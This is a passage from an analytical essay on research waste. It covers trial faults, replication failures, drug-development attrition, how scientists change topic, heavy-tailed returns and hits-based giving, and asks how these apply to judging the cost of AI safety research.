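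A larger problem is that these counts all treat any trial with one fault as waste. Pirosca and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerating bad health research*, used a similar rule to conclude that over 60 percent of trials were too flawed to believe. *Bad research is not all bad* (2023) objects that this rule is too simple because it condemns a whole trial for a high risk of bias in a single respect. The objection seems right. A trial in which patients knew which treatment they were getting may give a poor estimate of pain relief but a good estimate of deaths. The 85 percent is the share of studies with a fault, and the share of value lost must be smaller. Even careful users of the figure, such as Barnett and colleagues, miss this and take it to mean that 85 percent of studies give no return.

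### Repair, and the step from trials to dollars

Some of the loss is recoverable. Researchers can publish old results, and others can raise the share of trials with an adequate description of the treatment from 60 to 90 percent by checking references and writing to authors. Glasziou and Chalmers thought that such salvage might retrieve "up to 75% of the waste", but their own estimates of the losses don't support that. Salvage can't fix a bad design, so at best it would raise the number of usable studies from 12.5 to 50 per hundred, recovering 37.5 of the 87.5 lost, or 43 percent. The 75 percent seems to be the recoverable share of the well-designed studies. Repair also becomes less likely with time, because they estimate that data disappear at perhaps 7 percent a year, which would destroy half of them within ten years.

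Several estimates of the money lost to research waste come from multiplying a whole budget by 0.85. Glasziou and Chalmers got $170 billion a year from a budget of $200 billion. Macleod (2014) put the loss at $200 billion of the world's 2010 spending, and Barnett and colleagues put it at $228 billion for 2012. Each estimate assumes that a faulty study costs as much as a good one. But in the reflux study, 78 percent of the faulty trials had fewer than 350 participants, compared with 58 percent of the others. Small trials are generally cheaper, so the share of money lost is probably lower than the share of trials that are faulty.

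Trials are also a small part of the budget. According to Glasziou and Chalmers, they make up only 2 to 3 percent of biomedical studies, and according to the 2009 article, over two-thirds of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to basic research. For animal studies, almost their only evidence was a survey in which researchers guessed that half went unpublished. The total in the original article was explicitly conditional on the losses being ones that "apply more generally", which it described as a reasonable assumption. Later accounts mostly leave out the condition. 80,000 Hours' *Is most research a waste?* (2013) passed the article on to readers choosing careers, and Sisa, Izurieta and colleagues (2025), in *The art of reducing futile biomedical research*, write that 85 percent "of global research investment" is wasted each year.

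### What the estimate leaves out

A trial can be well designed, promptly published and clearly reported, and still answer a question that nobody needed answered. Chalmers and Glasziou give the example of knee arthritis, where only 9 percent of patients wanted more research on drugs but over 80 percent of trials tested them. In *Patient and public involvement in reducing health and care research waste*, Minogue, Cooke and colleagues (2018) asked patients and members of the public who took part in research which kind of waste mattered most. The 19 who replied chose waste in setting priorities, which the 85 percent figure does not count.

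Researchers have not settled on a classification that would cover all of this. Sisa and colleagues use three classes: flawed or badly reported work, work that cannot change what people already know, and work that makes estimates less precise, for example by adding another small study with its own methods. Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search*, use a scheme of five classes called MINUS:

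- *methodological*: poor design or conduct
- *invisible*: unpublished, inaccessible or discontinued work
- *negligible*: needless duplication, or work begun without a search of the literature
- *underreported*: incomplete or inconsistent reports
- *structural*: wrong priorities, poor management, or findings that never enter practice

Researchers found 93 reviews that tried to assess research waste. Of these, 51 looked at methods and 42 at reporting, but only 22 looked at structural waste and 20 at needless work. The reviewers used eleven different tools just to grade the quality of systematic reviews. With so many measures in use, nobody can say with much confidence whether total waste has fallen since 2009. In *Research waste is still a scandal*, Glasziou and Chalmers (2018) thought there had been progress, but that there was "still a long way to go".

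### Replication projects

Checking a study for known faults can't establish whether its result is true. Replication projects test this more directly by running published experiments again. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies in 2015. Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same for 18 laboratory experiments in economics in 2016. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers.

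| Field | Originals | Successful replications | Size of the new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 studies from three journals, 2008 | 36% were statistically significant, against 97% of the originals | About half the original on average |
| Economics | 18 experiments from two journals, 2011–14 | 61% were significant in the same direction | About two-thirds of the original on average |
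| Cancer biology | 50 experiments from papers of 2010–12 | 46% of effects met most of the project's criteria | Median 85% smaller |

The percentages can't be used to rank the fields, because the projects chose papers and defined success differently. In 2025, for example, a Brazilian project on the country's biomedical experiments reported success rates between 15 and 45 percent, depending on how it defined success.

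The cancer project found the same reporting fault in laboratory work that Chalmers and Glasziou had not measured. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors, and many of those authors gave little or no help.

In 2015, Leonard Freedman, Iain Cockburn and Timothy Simcoe estimated that half of American spending on preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work that comes before human trials, goes to findings that others can't reproduce (reported in Wilson, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments*). That is about $28 billion a year. They combined published error rates for study design, materials, laboratory protocols, and analysis and reporting, rather than repeating experiments. Because those rates and their overlap are uncertain,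 the irreproducible share could be anywhere from 18 to 88.5 percent, and the $28 billion figure is only a rough midpoint.

### Why a failed replication doesn't make the original useless

A replication can fail even when the effect is real. Suppose a team recruits enough people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If the true effect is half that size, the chance falls to about 37 percent. This is a common situation because journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be too large. The new experiment may also differ from the old one in a way that matters, such as the strain of mouse or the population of volunteers. Even when the original finding is false, other researchers may have benefited from its method or data, or from investigating why it failed. Wilson and colleagues mention a more optimistic view, that a failure is an opportunity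 to improve standards.

A false finding doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A simulation by Barnett and colleagues assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true, that a laboratory detects a true one 80 percent of the time, and that a careful laboratory wrongly confirms a false one 5 percent of the time. These assumptions imply that, out of 1,000 hypotheses, careful laboratories would confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of their positive findings would be wrong. Laboratories making the least possible effort would wrongly confirm 67 percent of false hypotheses, so about 88 percent of their positive findings would be wrong. Only the difference between 36 and 88 percent is avoidable waste. Barnett and colleagues admit that the one-in-ten assumption is speculative, but the calculation shows why a replication rate can't be read as a rate of avoidable error.

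Barnett and colleagues also used the model to test random audits as a remedy. Without audits, laboratories competing to publish as much as possible reduced their effort towards the minimum in nearly all runs. Auditing about 2 percent of papers prevented this in 95 percent of runs. For work funded by the National Institutes of Health, such audits would cost an estimated $15.9 million a year. The model assumes that auditors can recognise false findings and that audited laboratories then try harder, so the result justifies only a trial of audits.

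### Antibodies that miss their target

Some faults are easier to blame on the people who made them. Biologists use antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target, to find a particular protein in a sample. A laboratory can check an antibody by applying it to cells engineered to lack the target. If there is still a signal, the antibody is sticking to something else.

In *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples...*, Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026) started from 614 commercial antibodies that had been through such tests, 97 of which had failed in every use tested. They found publications for 35 of the failures, and 640 of 760 papers (84 percent) contained no evidence that the authors had checked the antibody themselves. Those 640 papers used at least 8,064 animal samples and 4,424 human tissue samples. All the papers involved antibodies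 that had failed, so the 84 percent may not hold for antibodies in general.

Biddle and colleagues use the word "waste" more carefully than most writers on the subject. They describe the samples in the 640 papers as "at risk of waste", because an antibody that failed a standard test might still work in some other experiment, and some authors may have checked theirs without saying so. If 30 percent had checked, the number of animal samples at risk would fall to 5,645. They reserve "waste" for the 2,217 animal samples and 3,437 human samples used with antibodies that manufacturers have since withdrawn, because nobody can now repeat those experiments.

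They also asked 107 researchers about their habits. Of these, 72 percent said they had used at least one recommended method of checking, but only 34 percent had heard of the standard framework for it. Respondents blamed time, cost and lack of support from supervisors. A doctoral student with no budget for the test can find it hard to avoid a fault that the field as a whole could avoid.

### Machine learning

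A machine-learning experiment is largely a computer program, so another team should be able to run it again. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86 percent of the papers that shared both code and data, and 33 percent of those that shared only data. Badly documented code was nearly as useful as well-documented code. These rates are rough because the sample was small, and researchers with solid results may be more willing to share their code, but releasing code takes very little effort.

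Running the code again catches only some faults. It misses data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is, because the second run repeats the same error. In a 2023 paper on the use of machine learning in other sciences, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields.

Research can also be wasted when chance differences in scores are mistaken for progress. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) re-tested methods for improving how small language models do mathematics. A popular test had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer added over three percentage points, and scores varied widely with the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. When the methods were tested under the same conditions, many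 of the gains reported for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, shrank or disappeared. Repeating each test with many seeds would have shown this at the time. AI safety researchers who test language models can make the same mistakes.

No study seems to have estimated an equivalent of the 85 percent figure for machine learning, and doing so would be hard. Clinical trials have registries, so researchers can count how many trials began and how many reported results. Most machine-learning experiments are not registered, so nobody knows how many went unreported.

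### Common faults and correctable ones

These losses are common enough that a defender of AI safety research can fairly say a productive field may have a great many of them. Chalmers and Glasziou accepted that some waste is "inevitable and bearable", but they blamed most of the waste in their 85 percent estimate on "correctable problems" and ended with a list of corrections, such as requiring every trial to be registered at the start.

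Glasziou and Chalmers reject waste as a reason to cut budgets, and in a postscript to their 2017 article they opposed President Trump's proposed cuts to medical research. Their position resembles the argument from normal waste but rests on a separate claim, that medical research is cost-effective even with the waste included. Barnett (2025) argues similarly in *90% of scientific research is crap* that vaccines and other life-saving technologies make up for the rest. He also thinks much better of studies that failed but taught their authors something than of studies spoiled by an avoidable error. Anyone who argues that AI safety research is worth its cost despite the waste needs evidence of what the successful part of the field has achieved.

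Where avoidable faults are common, reducing them can also be a better use of money than funding more research. If three independent faults each affect half of studies, eliminating one would raise the number of sound studies from 12.5 to 25 per hundred, as much as doubling the budget would. Pirosca and colleagues suggest that funders of trials set aside closer to 10 percent of their budgets for reducing waste and improving quality. A funder that set aside 10 percent could pay for 90 studies instead of 100, and would get the same number without design faults if the share with such faults fell from 50 percent to about 44.

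## How often do researchers abandon a line of work?

A trial with no avoidable faults can still show that a drug doesn't work, and the company then usually abandons it. Companies abandon more than nine in ten of the drugs they start testing in people. In most other fields, nobody records what researchers abandon. Studies of academic careers show that scientists often change topic, usually to something nearby, but don't show whether the old work had failed or was finished.

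### Drug development

Companies test a drug in people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, usually in a small group. Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and phase III tests it in more patients, often against existing treatments. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. Phase III costs the most, so a company saves money by dropping a bad drug before then.

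*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 industry programmes from 2000 to 2015, each testing one drug against one disease, and found that 13.8 percent led to approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) put the share at 6.7 percent for 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells data on drug development.

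| Stage | Share passing, Wong and colleagues | Share passing, Chancellor | Left from 1,000 programmes at Chancellor's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 66.4% | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 48.6% | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 59.0%, including approval | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | counted in phase III | 91.8% | 67 |
| Overall | 13.8% | 6.7% | 67 |

The last column applies Chancellor's rates in turn:

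1,000 × 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 67

Of the 933 failures, 527 occur in phase I, 341 in phase II and about 65 later. This count excludes losses before phase I, such as those Entwistle and colleagues found among rodent studies.

Wong and colleagues, the source of the older rates, originally printed 58.3 percent for phase II, but *Corrigendum* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reported errors in the phase II figures caused by a formatting problem in Excel. The 48.6 percent in the table is the average of their rates for each disease group, weighted by the number of programmes. The three older rates multiply to 19 percent, not the overall rate of 13.8 percent, because programmes still in phase II or III when the data ended count as successes at the phases they had passed, but the overall rate leaves them out.

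Much of the gap between 13.8 and 6.7 percent comes from how the studies counted. If a drug appeared in phase III with no record of phase II, Wong and colleagues assumed it had passed phase II. When they counted only recorded steps, as earlier studies had, their overall rate fell to 6.9 percent.

Citeline's own database provides better evidence of a decline. Its overall success rate fell from 10.4 percent in a 2014 analysis to 6.7 percent, and the share of drugs passing phase I dropped from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this partly to better judgement, since companies now look for early signs of benefit in phase I and drop weak drugs sooner. But dropping weak drugs sooner should raise success rates in phases II and III, and those have fallen too. Chancellor also cites harder diseases and a crowded market for cancer drugs.

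Over a longer period, the failure rate fell and then rose again. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) averaged 60 published estimates by decade and got about 90 percent for the 1960s, 80 percent for the 1980s and 91 percent for the 2010s. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports no recent change across the industry. Small companies' AI-enabled programmes passed phase I 75 percent of the time, well above the rate for comparable programmes, but did no better in phase II, and the sample was small.

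The average also covers a tenfold range. In Wong and colleagues' data, 3.4 percent of cancer programmes reached approval, compared with 33.4 percent of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases. The normal failure rate of drug development is therefore a clear standard for another field only if the writer specifies which part of drug development they mean.

### No effect or no market

Other researchers learn much more about a disease when a drug fails in patients than when a company drops it because it wouldn't sell. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review, cites a count of 218 failures between phase II and submission to regulators in 2013–15. Companies gave reasons for 174 of them. Of these, 52 percent failed for lack of effect, 24 percent for safety, 15 percent for strategic reasons and 6 percent for commercial ones.

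Filipova and colleagues found nearly the same split over six decades, attributing 77 percent of failures to biology. Several of them belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and a high biological share supports that cause, but the agreement with the other count is reassuring. The remaining 23.5 percent includes failures with undisclosed reasons, so it doesn't measure only commercial decisions.

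*Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies shelve drugs, describes Thymitaq, a cancer drug that was "clearly active" but not enough better than its rivals for its maker to keep investing. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* found no stated reason for abandoning 52 of 92 drugs.

Stated reasons can also conceal doubts about the science. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, sorted the explanations for 28,561 stopped trials and checked whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease. As one would expect, such evidence was scarcer for trials that stopped because the drug seemed not to work. It was also scarcer for trials whose stated reason was business or a lack of patients, but not for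 trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic stopped trials regardless of how promising they were, so the pattern suggests that some of the other trials lost their patients or funding because people had come to doubt that the drugs would work.

### Trials that stop early

Most drugs fail after a completed trial gives a disappointing result, but a trial that stops early often gives no result. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) followed 326 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2012. Of these, 98 (30 percent) stopped early, about the same share as a decade before. Of those 98, 37 percent stopped because of poor recruitment and only 16 percent because of futility, meaning that the trial had little prospect of showing a benefit.

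*Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates at university hospitals, 10 percent in Germany and 14 percent in California. It relied on the registry's "terminated" label, whereas Speich and colleagues also counted any trial that recruited less than 90 percent of its planned patients. The reasons were similar, with two-thirds of the terminated trials stopping for non-scientific reasons, mostly a shortage of patients. Those trials had run for a median of 974 days and enrolled a median of 14 people.

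When a team stops a trial for poor recruitment after nearly three years and 14 patients, it has usually learned that it couldn't recruit but hasn't answered its medical question. A more careful forecast of recruitment might have prevented much of this waste. A team that stops for futility, however, has learned something about the treatment and can spare further patients from an unhelpful trial.

Researchers sometimes resume work they had stopped. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China and found that 90 had restarted. The most common reasons for stopping were commercial or strategic decisions, at 26.9 percent, and lack of effect, at 22.4 percent.

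### How often scientists change topic

Academic research has no phases and no regulator, so researchers infer changes of direction from publications. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the subject codes on physicists' early papers with those on their late ones. They turned each set into a list of weights, g, and calculated

J = 1 − cosine similarity (g early, g late)

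J is 0 if a physicist's mix of topics stays the same and 1 if the earlier and later sets have no topic in common. A physicist who starts out working equally on topics A and B and ends up working equally on B and C scores 0.5. The number of physicists fell exponentially as J rose, so small changes were common and complete ones rare. Physicists also tended to move to related subjects and to return to topics they had worked on recently.

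*Explore with caution* (2019) mapped the interests of more than 180,000 authors in physics journals and found that most changed topic but stayed within the same broad area. An Zeng and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2019 that scientists now switch between topics more often than earlier generations did.

These measures miss any work that failed before publication. *LitPivot* (2026) gives a rare view of that stage, from the meeting notes of four completed computer science projects. The notes recorded 21 changes of direction prompted by earlier publications. In nine, the team set its idea apart from existing work, and in twelve it adopted established methods or strengthened its case. Four projects from one institution are a small sample, but a bibliometric study would have counted each as one uninterrupted line of work.

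### The pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Ryan Hill and colleagues, found that researchers are less likely to write a hit paper when they change direction. The study covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Hill and colleagues measured the change in direction by comparing the journals each paper cited with the journals its authors had cited in their recent work. They scored the difference from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap.

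About 7.4 percent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest from it. Patents also showed a penalty for moving away from earlier work, and the penalty has grown over the decades.

A simple comparison like this could mislead, because people may switch when their old work is going badly or they have run out of ideas. So Hill and colleagues also studied scientists whom outside events had pushed to switch. Scientists who had relied on other people's papers that were later retracted moved further from their earlier work than similar colleagues did, and their impact fell. Among the many scientists who moved into COVID-19 research during the pandemic, those whose earlier work was furthest from it did worst. These results don't show that switching was a mistake, because a scientist who leaves a collapsed field may do badly in a new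 one but might have done even worse by staying.

Researchers who change discipline may do worse partly because they are outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who changed discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions, even before they had time to build a reputation in their old discipline. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. But those who were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so selectors' prejudice can't be the whole explanation.

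### The decline of whole topics

A topic can also shrink because it succeeded. In 2004 Thomas Griffiths and Mark Steyvers used a statistical model to sort about 28,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* into 300 topics. Between 1991 and 2001, 54 of the topics grew steadily and 50 declined. One of the steepest declines was in gene sequencing and cloning, which had become routine, and biologists were writing fewer papers about the methods themselves.

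Counting the topics that declined doesn't show how many failed. Someone who knows the field has to look at why researchers left to tell the difference. The same is true of AI safety, where some groups have publicly dropped particular directions.

### What separates people who fail and then succeed

Abandoning a project is more useful if the next attempt benefits from it. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied repeated failure in three very different settings:

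- about 777,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where success meant getting the grant
- about 58,000 start-ups with venture capital, where success meant a stock market listing or a high-value sale
- about 170,000 terrorist attacks, where success, from the attackers' point of view, meant killing at least one person

People who eventually succeeded improved between their first failure and their last, which would not happen if success were only luck. If everyone had learned steadily, most would have succeeded after a few attempts, but many runs of failure were longer than chance would predict.

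Yin and colleagues explained this with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the sections of a grant application. For each part, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from their last k attempts. Reusing a good part saves time and leaves more effort for the weak ones. Below a critical value of k, people keep replacing parts that were already good, and their work stops improving. Above it, quality rises and each attempt takes less time than the one before. So a small difference in k near the critical value can determine whether someone eventually succeeds.

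The model predicts that the time between failures will shrink in a regular way for people on the way to success:

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−γ)

Here Tₙ is the nth gap between attempts, and γ measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If γ were 0.3, the tenth gap would be half as long as the first. In the data, the gaps shrank this way for people who later succeeded but not for those who didn't. The two groups' first attempts were similar in quality, but their second attempts already differed. Yin and colleagues also found this divergence when they compared first failures with those halfway through a run of failures or near its end.

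Nobody observed k directly, so the evidence for the mechanism is that it predicts the timing and quality of attempts in all three settings. The study also counts people who stopped trying as unsuccessful, though some of them probably left for something better. Grant applicants who fail get reviewers' comments within months, so they can see which parts to keep much more easily than researchers whose experiment fails for unclear reasons.

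### Repeating other people's dead ends

Researchers can usually learn from other people's failures only if the work is published, and abandoned work is less likely to be. In Speich and colleagues' sample, the odds of publication were about seven times as high for completed trials as for discontinued ones. Yerunkar and colleagues found results for 35 percent of terminated German trials and 78 percent of completed ones. In California the figures were 72 and 87 percent.

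When failures go unpublished, several teams can end up trying the same bad idea. Suppose teams try it one after another, each publishes its failure with probability q, and the first published failure makes everyone else stop. On average, 1/q teams will try the idea, which is nearly three teams at the German rate of 35 percent and 1.4 at the Californian rate. Real teams often work at the same time and don't read everything, which increases the repetition, but they also hear about failures from colleagues.

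Positive results are more likely to be published, so a dead end can look promising. If 20 teams test a false idea, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a positive result, and that may be the only result newcomers find.

The heart drug lorcainide is a well-known case. In 1980, British doctors gave it or a placebo to just under a hundred heart attack patients. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The doctors attributed the difference to chance, the drug's maker dropped it for commercial reasons, and the trial went unpublished until 1993. Meanwhile, many doctors prescribed related drugs to similar patients, until a large American trial reported in 1989 that two of them increased deaths. The British doctors later wrote that their results might have given an early warning. One small trial might not have changed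 anyone's mind, but nobody else could repeat it or add it to other evidence.

### Work that continues too long

A low rate of abandonment may be a bad sign. Chancellor argues that if companies aimed only for high success rates, they would develop nothing but close copies of existing drugs, and that each well-judged early stop should count as progress. Academic researchers have weaker reasons to stop. Hill and colleagues found that researchers' work has less impact when they move to a new subject, and academic projects usually have no fixed point at which someone has to decide whether to continue.

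Senior researchers can also keep a direction going longer than it would otherwise last. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that the eminent scientists' presence had discouraged alternatives, though it doesn't show that their ideas were wrong.

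Research on the genetics of depression is a clearer case of failing work that continued. For more than two decades, psychiatrists tested a small set of genes that seemed biologically plausible, usually in samples of a few hundred or a few thousand people. Occasional positive results encouraged further studies. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues checked the 18 most studied genes, each of which had featured in at least ten papers on depression, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. If psychiatrists had dropped them ten years earlier, they would have wasted less research, but their field would have had a higher count of abandoned directions.

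## When is a high failure rate worth paying for?

A failure rate, like a count of abandoned directions, can mislead because it leaves out what the projects cost and what the successes return.

Suppose a funder pays for 100 projects at $1 million each. Ninety-five return nothing, four return $5 million each and one returns $200 million. The portfolio returns $220 million, more than twice its cost, with a failure rate of 95 percent. If the largest return were $50 million instead, the failure rate would be the same, but the portfolio would return only $70 million and the funder would lose $30 million. The best project has to return $80 million for the funder to break even, and the funder can't tell from the failure rate whether it will.

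Real companies show a similar pattern. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares American firms that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with other new firms of the same industry, year and starting size. By 2007, 75 percent of the venture-backed firms had shut down, compared with 66 percent of the others. Yet the surviving venture-backed firms employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed only 0.67 times as many as theirs had. The group with fewer failures was therefore the worse choice for anyone who wanted jobs. This doesn't prove that venture capital caused the growth, because the investors may have picked firms with better prospects.

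### A few large successes

Returns are heavy-tailed when a few projects supply most of the total value. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities, and found that the top 10 percent produced between 48 and 93 percent of the returns. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55 percent of American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. They had to estimate many of the sale prices, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

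A funder who depends on rare successes needs enough attempts to have a good chance of getting one. If each project independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n projects is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project has a 1 percent chance of success, 20 projects give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 projects give a 63 percent chance. Getting to 95 percent takes about 300 projects. Adding more projects helps much less if they share a weakness, such as an assumption that turns out to be false.

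Even a good portfolio can easily lose money. Suppose a funder backs 100 projects, each with a 1 percent chance of returning $200 million. The funder has a 37 percent chance of getting no such return, a 37 percent chance of getting one, and a 26 percent chance of getting two or more. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments shouldn't condemn a technology programme for having many failures, and that luck won't average out even across a large number of projects.

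It seems to be very hard for funders to spot winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm had given to companies when they first invested. The scores barely predicted eventual returns, with a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The data cover only companies that the firm accepted, so the partners may still have been good at turning down bad ones.

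### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, has made this reasoning part of its policy. *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, explained the policy when the funder was called Open Philanthropy. The funder would support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, it would be indifferent between a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000.

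Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists are well placed to make such bets because they don't have to earn a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. An idea with strong evidence and expert support has probably found funders already.

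Like Hindsight and TRACES, these histories start from successes. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem in a footnote and replied that the examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists, which limits how many failures there could have been per success. That helps a little, but the number is still unknown. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done.

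In the essay, Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or strict avoidance of conflicts of interest, and admitted that this created a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed. To limit that risk, staff were to study each subject deeply, look for the best counterarguments, tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, and consider how much damage a misguided project could do. He also ruled out deception and coercion, however promising the cause.

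Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a 2025 revision of the essay, is more cautious. It acknowledges the organisation's models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to favour safer grants. Staff forecast the odds of success and check their forecasts later. They turn down a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. The revision lists successes but also disappointments, such as gene-drive technology against malaria, which has advanced but hasn't yet saved lives. Another is that after COVID-19, most of the pandemic funding that grantees campaigned for never came.

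The admission about optimism matters because a heavy-tailed portfolio depends heavily on one small probability. In the 100-project example, a 1 percent chance of a $200 million success gives an expected return of $220 million, counting the four smaller successes. If the true chance is 0.4 percent, the expected return is $100 million and there is no profit. The funder might never notice the error, because 100 projects would produce no large success 37 percent of the time at the higher chance and 67 percent of the time at the lower one.

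Funders can also be too quick to declare a hit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that only a few successes can justify a hits-based programme. One example is $143,000 in grants from 2023 that helped start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund is right to look at its largest successes, since they probably account for most of the value. However, the $160 million is a cost to another funder. It shows that funder's confidence in the group, but the benefit depends on what the research achieves.

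### New options and known ones

Money spent on an untested method can't be spent on one that already works. Management scholars call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The right balance depends partly on how long the funder can use what it finds.

Suppose a known method returns $1.5 million a year for every $1 million spent. An untested method has a 10 percent chance of returning $4 million a year and otherwise returns nothing, and one year's trial will settle which. For a single year, the trial is a poor bet, with an expected return of $0.4 million. Over ten years, it is a good one. The funder expects $0.4 million in the first year, then switches to the new method if it worked and goes back to the known one if it didn't. Each later year is worth

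0.1 × $4 million + 0.9 × $1.5 million = $1.75 million

The total is $16.15 million, compared with $15 million for using the known method throughout. The trial is worth funding only if the funder has at least six years.

Having little time weakens the case for trying untested methods, provided that a known method exists. This matters in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years. But if the known methods will not be good enough by then, their return is close to nothing, and untested methods are worth trying even with little time left.

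Choosing unusual projects may also harm results less than one would expect. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, lets its programme directors overrule outside reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney, two researchers on innovation policy, found that the directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, without a significant loss in short-term performance. This suggests that funders can support more adventurous work without accepting much worse results, although short-term performance is a limited test for an agency that wants rare breakthroughs.

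### A cheap test first

Funders can often reduce the cost of failure without reducing the failure rate, by paying for a small test before the full project. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should pay for it. Now suppose there is a test that comes out positive 10 percent of the time, and that a positive result raises the chance of success to 10 percent. After a positive result, the project is worth

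0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890

The test is positive one time in ten, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than $89. The project's overall chance of success is still 1 percent. The gain comes from not spending $110 when the test is negative.

The same method can turn a profit on the losing portfolio from the start of this section, in which the best project returned $50 million. Suppose a $100,000 test on each of the 100 projects eliminates 80 of the 95 failures and none of the successes. The tests cost $10 million, and finishing the remaining 20 projects costs another $18 million. The portfolio still returns $70 million, so a loss of $30 million becomes a profit of $42 million. Ninety-five projects still fail, but 80 of them now cost $100,000 each instead of $1 million.

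A real test would also reject some good projects. If it had a one-in-five chance of rejecting each success, the expected profit would fall to about $29 million. The profit would disappear only if the test rejected nearly two-thirds of the successes. In a heavy-tailed portfolio, however, the profit depends heavily on whether the test rejects the best project, and unusual ideas may look worst in an early test.

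Some work can't be tested cheaply. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capitalists invested in biofuel and solar companies, found that the technology had to be proven in large plants, and mostly withdrew. Advances elsewhere can make testing cheaper. The nuclear company TerraPower would once have had to spend several billion dollars building a power station to test its design, but its engineers can now do much of the early testing by simulation.

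### An argument that astrologers could use

There are good reasons to pay for work that will probably fail. But the argument from normal waste makes a stronger claim, that because failure is common, it is no reason to spend less. This argument proves too much, because it would also protect a field that never succeeds, such as astrology.

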